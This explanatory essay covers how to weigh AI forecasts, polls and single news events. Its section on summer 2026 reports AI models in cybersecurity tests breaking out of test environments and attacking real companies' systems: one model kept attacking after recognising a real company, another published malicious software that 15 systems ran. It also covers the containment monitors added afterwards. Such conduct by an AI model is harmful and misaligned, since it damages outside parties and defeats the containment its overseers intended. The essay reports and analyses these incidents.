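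The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that when experts disagree, weighing them up won't reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. This pessimism has some merit when novices judge AI experts by their arguments and credentials. Track records are a fairer test of it, because a few experts' forecasts have now been scored.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who forecast alone and then exchanged written arguments in teams. The organisers paid participants for accuracy and for persuading others. The median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave it a 1% chance. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the median forecast for extinction was 3% among experts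 and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's view. They say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

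Participants commenting on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought comment threads were a poor place to change anyone's mind and would have preferred calls. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the result shows that tired volunteers didn't persuade one another in writing, and better conditions might have changed more minds. It still counts against the hope that two well-informed groups will converge once they discuss the arguments.

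### What happened when the questions came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI performance. The Forecasting Research Institute looked up how much probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
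| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so an outsider should trust the experts somewhat more on how fast AI improves. But both groups did badly. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have got. The four questions are also less evidence than they appear to be, because all four reflect the same surprise, that AI progress sped up.

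The two groups did equally well over all 38 questions because the superforecasters were more accurate on topics other than AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes a year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters generally expected less change, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology and less accurate on AI. This is a reason to ask for a track record on AI specifically, and to be careful with forecasters known for predicting elections and wars.

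Knowledge and practice did help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The gap was about as large as the one between an average participant and one near the bottom 3%.

However, two formulas did better than individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters. One formula assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. It may have slightly beaten the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

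Medians help because overly optimistic forecasts offset overly pessimistic ones. They can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, which is why the median forecasts still missed the olympiad gold.

Extending a trend works well because nobody's convictions about whether AI is a bubble or the end of the world can distort it. The Institute adds that many of the questions were easy for the formulas, because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The method also needs a series of past measurements. A reporter can use it to estimate what AI will score on a test next year, provided that scores aren't already close to the maximum, but can't use it to predict the first event of its kind.

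### A panel that answers every month

The tournament asked its questions once, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in June 2025 and will run for three years, puts new ones to a standing group every month. At launch, the Institute listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Forty-one of the computer scientists were professors, most of them at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. Members explain their forecasts as well as giving numbers. The Institute plans to score the forecasts as outcomes become known, which should eventually show whose forecasts deserve attention.

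Events have already tested three of the panel's forecasts.

| Question | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040? | 60% | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

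The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. A 60% forecast of something that happened earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the timing makes the forecast look worse. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply less than 10% by November 2026. Most forecasters presumably expected AI to improve, so their forecasts would imply an even lower chance in the early years. The panel was also deeply divided, with the most optimistic quarter of the experts saying at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less. Someone who heard only the median would have missed how unsure the experts were and that some of them were close to right.

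The programming forecast failed faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost immediately. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller improvement than it looks from the percentages. The forecast was still much too low, but scores are hard to forecast when each problem solved adds nearly seven percentage points.

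The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Instead, it doubled less than three weeks after the survey opened, when METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. In August 2026, that May result was still the latest in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Companies have since released stronger models, so if METR measures one before the year ends, the final figure will probably exceed the median forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters and the public.

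METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because an evaluation takes at least a week or two and it lacks the staff to test everything. Anyone forecasting the time horizon is therefore partly forecasting which models METR will test. The curve that turns test results into a time horizon adds more uncertainty. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would raise the 80% time horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Applied to Mythos, that would turn 3 hours into as much as 6. The three groups' medians are within half an hour of each other, so an observer can't use this question to decide which group knows more.

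All three forecasts erred, or seem likely to have erred, in the same direction. That is suggestive, but scoring forecasts early favors finding underestimates. Events in the first week of January can show that a forecast of 14% for 2026 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over, so the first mistakes to come to light will nearly always be underestimates. The tournament's record is better evidence that experts underestimate AI progress, because its four AI questions were part of a batch that the Institute scored together.

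### The enthusiasts' year

Readers of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, were a less distinguished group but forecast 2025 rather well. At the end of 2024 the site invited them, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to make their predictions. Of the 421 people who answered, 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very fast progress, to score the answers.

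| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
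| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of these medians were almost exact and one was seven points too high. The Cybench forecast was the clear miss among the tests. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the gap nearly 13 points. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering.

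These are medians of several hundred people's forecasts, so they had the same advantage over individual forecasts as the tournament's medians, and they covered only one year. Even so, people who expected very fast progress forecast that year's test scores well, shortly before results on a programming test surprised the Institute's more eminent experts. An outsider who dismissed the enthusiasts as cranks would have ignored a useful source.

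They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They put public concern at about three times its actual level, perhaps because they assumed that other people would soon find AI as important as they did. They also put revenue at only about half the actual figure. Extending the trend would also have given too low a figure. Many respondents multiplied the latest figure by two or three, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. When a company has only one or two years of sales growth, forecasters have to guess a good deal about which trend to extend.

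Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating that year. The group was extremely worried about AI but still underestimated how soon a company would report this risk, mostly because many doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise.

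Respondents who expected superhuman machines by 2030 made slightly less accurate one-year forecasts than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be luck. One-year accuracy therefore doesn't settle the argument about when such machines will arrive, let alone the one about extinction.

### What the question asked

All these comparisons assume that forecasters answered the question that the report describes. The panel's best-known result, the 23% for rapid progress that the Institute had to reword, shows how that can go wrong. The question described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. titotal, a blogger who argued for the correction, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

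- How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The Institute asked the last of these questions, described the middle one in a footnote, and reported the answers as if it had asked the first.

The difference is large enough to matter. Suppose a panel member thinks rapid progress is 12% likely. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will disagree about what counts. She should then expect about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15%). So an answer of 23% can come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 12% likely, or from someone who misread the question and thinks it is 23% likely. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. That isn't surprising,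 because the question filled three and a half pages, nearly all of which described the scenarios.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a decent reason for asking its question indirectly. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the Institute can score the forecasts. titotal accepts this and suggests asking two questions, a direct one to learn what experts believe and another to score their forecasts. The Institute maintains that the error doesn't affect its report's main findings, but no correction can show which question each member thought he was answering. A copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong still has the original "23% chance".

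Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the "slow" one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Members who expect less progress than that have no scenario to choose, and those without a firm view may take the slow scenario as the sensible minimum and adjust upwards.

Wording affects long-range forecasts even more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some gap is reasonable, since companies take time to adopt what machines can do, but 69 years seems too long for that alone. Framing the question differently moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

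The format in which people give their answers can make a very large difference when probabilities are very small. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave a chance of extinction roughly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The examples that accompanied the two versions may explain part of the difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. A legislator who reads that experts put extinction at 5% should find out whether they had to answer with a percentage.

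### Where the weight goes

The trend in past scores is probably the best starting point for forecasting AI's score on an established test a year or two ahead. No group of forecasters in the tournament beat it, and on ForecastBench it came closer than the panel's experts or superforecasters did. The next best guide is the median forecast of a group with a scored record. The AI experts' medians deserve more weight than the superforecasters', adjusted upward because they have been too low. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts are also worth considering, though only one good year supports them. A single forecaster without a scored record on AI deserves much less weight than any of these medians, even if that person is the head of an AI company or its most quotable critic.

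Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, revenue or public opinion deserve less weight, because forecasters have fewer past measurements to extrapolate from, and the forecasts that have been checked against outcomes were often wrong by a factor of two or three.

No one has yet earned extra weight for their forecasts of catastrophe. There are no outcomes to score, and in the tournament the people who forecast the near future best did not lean towards higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. One substitute is to look for the people who best predict other forecasters' answers. In the tournament, they gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Sceptics may find this encouraging, but a person can accurately predict the opinions of a group that is wrong.

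Forecasters may build track records on harm from AI sooner than on extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the panel expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The median expert also gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. A forecaster who gets many such questions right will have shown some understanding of how AI causes damage and how governments respond. That would be more relevant to catastrophe than a good guess about a mathematics test, though it would still fall far short of showing that the forecaster can predict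 catastrophe.

The legislator has to vote before any of this happens. He could ask whether the reporting bill would be worth its cost at the lower of the tournament's two median forecasts for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%. If it would, he doesn't need to decide which group to believe.

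## Reading an incident or a breakthrough

Most news about AI comes as single events, such as a disappointing model, a proof or a break-in. The legislator may hear of several in a week, each already interpreted for him, and any of them could reach him the day before a vote. Two sets of events, one in August 2025 and one in the summer of 2026, pushed opinion about AI in opposite directions. The first headlines about both were a poor guide to what had happened.

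Six questions help a reader work out what a single event shows. They are best asked in order, because a reader needs to know what happened before judging what it implies.

1. What happened, according to the primary document? This is the account by the people who observed the event or hold the records, such as a company's incident report or the study behind a headline.
2. Under what conditions did it happen?
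3. Out of how many trials?
4. Who chose to disclose it, and why now?
5. Would a well-informed person have expected it anyway?
6. Which of the four kinds of belief does it bear on: what AI can do now, how fast it will improve, what harm it does today, or how likely a catastrophe is?

### August 2025: talk of a stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. The software that chose a faster or slower version of the model for each question broke on the first day, so GPT-5 often looked worse than it was. Within a week, Newport (2025) asked in the New Yorker, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* On 18 August, Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing", and shares in several AI companies fell the next day. Readers could easily combine the two stories and conclude that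 the technology had stalled and its customers had noticed.

The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group that began at the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. In the first half of 2025, the group reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. It counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. Pilots with a modest benefit, or ones nobody had measured, didn't qualify.

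The number also depends on what one divides by. 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one successfully into use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a success rate of four in five. Fortune is only partly to blame, because the researchers also described the figure as 5% of pilots in their summary, and a reporter had to read as far as the chart to see the problem.

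Project NANDA also had an interest in the result. Challapally and colleagues argue that company tools fail because the tools don't remember or learn from feedback. They recommend agents that do, which is close to what the project builds. They may be right, but their figures describe how companies were adopting AI in early 2025, and nobody had taken the same measurements a year before. The report therefore provided almost no evidence about whether AI was still improving. Its fieldwork had also ended before GPT-5 came out.

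GPT-5 was evidence about the speed of progress, and the best measurement available didn't show a stall. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April. That was roughly in line with the earlier trend. People were disappointed because they had expected much more, partly because OpenAI had encouraged them to.

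*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is an example of a more careful response to disappointment. Its author had thought very fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. Compared with the start of the year, the post's estimates after GPT-5 are lower: the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development falls from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

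The earlier expectation was that very fast progress might produce systems that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Instead, the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but not enough to keep automation by 2029 as likely as before. The estimate for 2033 fell much less because steady progress was also evidence against an imminent slowdown, which the word "stall" leaves out.

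A reader of the post asked whether this was still too large a change to base on one release. OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors, in which case GPT-5 would be weak evidence of what the company could build. The objection is fair, though the post also relied on a year of data.

So far, the revision looks like it went in the wrong direction. The author expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would roughly triple them in the nine months to May 2026. METR's result that month was well above that. Writing down one's expectations doesn't guarantee a good forecast, but the author had moved by at most ten points, and anyone can see which assumption failed. People who had concluded that AI was finished had much more to revise. Customers also kept paying, and the leading AI companies' 2025 revenue beat even the enthusiasts' forecasts.

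### Summer 2026: models inside other people's systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had also entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Many of the first headlines described these cases as escapes too. On 31 July, Muncaster (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* that Anthropic's models had broken free. Axios corrected its first-day story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), to make clear that by Anthropic's account the models had not escaped. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) avoided the problem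 by keeping to the company's own words. The mistake persisted into September, when Moon (2026) published *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, although the summary below that headline blamed a misconfiguration.

The primary document for the Anthropic case is the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic had given its Claude models a standard exercise in breaking into a fictional organisation's computer and finding a hidden piece of information. It told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models had none of the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits.

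One model, Opus 4.7, then attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

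In July Anthropic judged all this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed it. On 9 September Anthropic largely withdrew that judgement. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thought its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It added that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

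A reader who had replaced "Claude escaped" with "somebody misconfigured a test" would have had to revise that view again in September, because the misconfiguration explains how the models got online but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after it had recognised a real company.

### One in 23,500, or four in five

Anthropic found the July incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it mostly measures how often a mistake put a model in a position to attack someone, not what the model does once it is there. For the September account, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because those models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that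 the setting was simulated.

The company had also read too much into a small sample. In July it was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped by itself. When researchers later reran that model from earlier points in the episode, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The July search had also missed some test runs. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

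### Who told the public, and when

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure reflected real worry or marketing. Frightening models can make a company look advanced, and Anthropic also argues for a coordinated slowing of AI development, which alarming incidents help justify. But exploiting weak passwords is poor advertising, and the company had to admit that it hadn't noticed the attacks for months. The two victims it first managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

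Four companies reported break-ins within two months, and the dates suggest that this was because people had only just started to search, rather than because of an outbreak. Anthropic started looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, and the next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. Google's dated from May. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs such incidents on his blog, notes that Irregular was involved in the incidents at all four companies. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which gave reporters much less to write about.

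Meta and Google were less forthcoming than Anthropic. The Information published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* as an exclusive, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). Huo's public radio report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), called the company's statement brief and vague. Google confirmed its case after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Google's explanation that its model had guessed its way into three websites it mistook for part of the test. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping this quiet for months. The accusation is fair if Google knew in May, but Anthropic's experience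 shows that a company can fail to notice such an incident.

With so little information, even careful readers could disagree about what Meta's model had done. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, wrote that the model had gone online "on its own", whereas Meta blamed Irregular for letting it online. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, which has two entries for what seems to be the same event. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records that the model altered another company's internal systems, which counts as harm to property. A policymaker who used the monitor to count incidents would count this one twice, once as harmless and once as harmful.

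### What the break-ins were evidence of

A well-informed person would have expected much of this. If a company trains a model to break into computers, tells it to break into one and accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, the model will probably attack something real. It was more surprising that several of the world's richest companies had failed to check for that connection, and that a model could recognise that a target was real and continue the attack.

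So the incidents should change some beliefs more than others. They provide little new evidence about what AI can do now, since people already knew that models could exploit weak passwords. OpenAI's case provides more, because its models found a new flaw. The incidents provide almost no evidence about how fast AI will improve. The harm they caused was real but small. The evidence about the risk of catastrophe is mixed. The models continued despite signs that they were in real systems, and their makers didn't notice for months. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be, but had not revealed a new kind of failure. Anyone drawing conclusions from an incident can likewise specify which belief it changed.

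Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) reacted within days of Meta's disclosure. The senator's letter on the incidents described the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access, which fits OpenAI's case better than Meta's or Anthropic's. The error doesn't undermine her main argument, that federal standards for testing and containment, and a duty to disclose, should be in place before a more consequential incident happens. Companies ran dangerous tests without checking whether the test machines were online, and that is enough to support her argument whether or not a model escaped or wanted anything.

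Companies did change their practices afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model in real time when it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets online. METR began an independent investigation, and in October Abdullahi (2026) reported on how much access its researchers had received, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

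### Why single events loom large

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) showed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people listened to lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 99 listeners judged which sex had appeared more often, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

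Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Most people who read about Claude's break-ins will remember the model that published malicious software rather than the 141,000 runs in which nothing of the kind happened. Stories that dismiss AI are also helped by this, because "95% of pilots fail" is much easier to recall than a chart with six percentages.

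*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a whole society can make this mistake. When people hear a claim repeatedly, it seems more plausible, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Some join in because they take other people's belief as evidence. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Activists, companies and politicians can start such a cascade on purpose by publicising a well-chosen case.

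Each new disclosure in the summer of 2026 reminded people of the earlier ones. Introducing the Meta story, Huo's host said that AI had "once again been caught breaking into other people's computers". That was true, but a listener could easily mistake the reminder for new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein don't claim that cascades are always mistaken. A cascade can also draw attention to a danger that people had wrongly ignored, so spotting one doesn't show whether the worry is sound.

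Attention also fades, and *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes this as part of a five-stage issue-attention cycle. First, only specialists care about a problem. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that something can be done. Third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and fourth, their interest declines. Finally, the issue drops out of the news, although any laws and agencies created in the meantime remain.

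Downs observed that conditions are often worse before the alarm than during it, and the break-ins fit this well. Anthropic's models were attacking real systems in January and April, when nobody was writing about it, and the company had suspended such tests by the time the headlines appeared. The amount of coverage was therefore a poor measure of the danger at any moment. It will also be a poor measure when reporters lose interest, as Ezra Klein thought they did after the first shock of ChatGPT.

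### When one event should change a mind

A single event sometimes justifies a large change of view, especially if it is the first of its kind. People can use warnings about availability bias as an excuse for never reacting to anything.

The clearest case is a claim that something can't happen. Anyone who believed AI couldn't prove a major mathematical conjecture had to drop that belief in November 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. One correct proof is enough to show that AI can do this, however many other conjectures the system had failed to prove. The number of attempts does matter for judging how reliably AI can do it again.

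A first event also matters a lot to someone whose confidence rested on a clean record. Suppose an official thinks that AI companies' tests will accidentally harm outsiders about once a year or about once a century, and she leans towards once a century because she has never heard of a case. At least one case in the first year she pays attention is about 60 times more probable if the higher rate is correct. She should change her mind a lot, even if the harm was trivial. Learning that the victims hadn't noticed should shift her view further, because never having heard of a case is weak evidence if accidents go unnoticed.

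*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) argues that an accident causes more alarm when people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear reactor, can cause enormous alarm. The inference can be sensible even when experts consider the reaction excessive. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it showed that operators could misread a reactor for hours.

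By this reasoning, Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures deserved a larger reaction than Meta's and Google's. After July, anyone could have guessed that other companies using the same testing firm had the same problem. Google's case in September mostly confirmed that guess, although it got a headline about a "first known breakout".

### Do headlines about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics of AI companies object to dramatic stories for a different reason. They think talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a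 convenient result afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and showed others headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They then measured how worried participants were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

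This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. A survey respondent can be very worried about everything at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. A few headlines also can't reproduce months of coverage, and the participants were members of the public, not editors or legislators. Finding out whether a summer of stories about break-ins displaced reporting on biased software would require counting articles and hearings.

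The experiments show that headlines can change how concerned people are about catastrophe, at least right after reading them. This raises the question of what happened to public opinion in the autumn of 2026, after many such headlines.

### How far the American public moved

In September, Reuters reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) that 39% of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That was a record, but Reuters and its pollster, Ipsos, had first asked the question only in March. The poll's margin of error was three points. If August's sample was of similar size, the margin for the difference between the two polls was about four points, so the three-point rise could easily have been chance.

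Polls taken before and after the break-ins were disclosed show little change in opinion. In March, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after the disclosures, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53%. Polling by Gallup and Bentley University also found that opinion had shifted before the disclosures. Semafor reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the year to May, when Gallup did its latest interviews.

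Views on the pace of AI look just as steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought so in February, and AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought it was developing too fast in October. But YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The gap between YouGov's May figure and AP's October figure is more likely to come from different samples and slightly different questions than from a fall in concern.

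The wording of a question can affect poll results more than months of news. Reuters found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. About a week later, Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 77% favoured at least a slowdown: 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys based on random samples and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available. In Pew's June survey, 37% did so, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones, so that finding doesn't depend on the wording.

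Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That figure doesn't measure how likely they thought the threat was, and it can't show that concern has risen without an earlier answer to the same question. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

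YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI progress, so the difference probably has more to do with whom each group listens to, or with what AI has come to stand for politically. In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. The gap was much smaller when Pew asked about concern and excitement in June, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

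People's feelings about AI may also have become stronger without changing direction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Someone who already thought AI did more harm than good would give Quinnipiac the same answer even if she became angrier.

None of these polls can isolate the effect of the break-ins. In September, a researcher also resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity, major AI companies called for slower development, and data centres were a local issue in an election campaign. Reuters found that 69% of respondents had followed the news about the companies' calls, so even a clear jump in concern that month would have had several possible causes. To separate them, a pollster would have to assign stories to readers at random,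 as Hoes and Gilardi did.

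## Deciding how far to change one's mind

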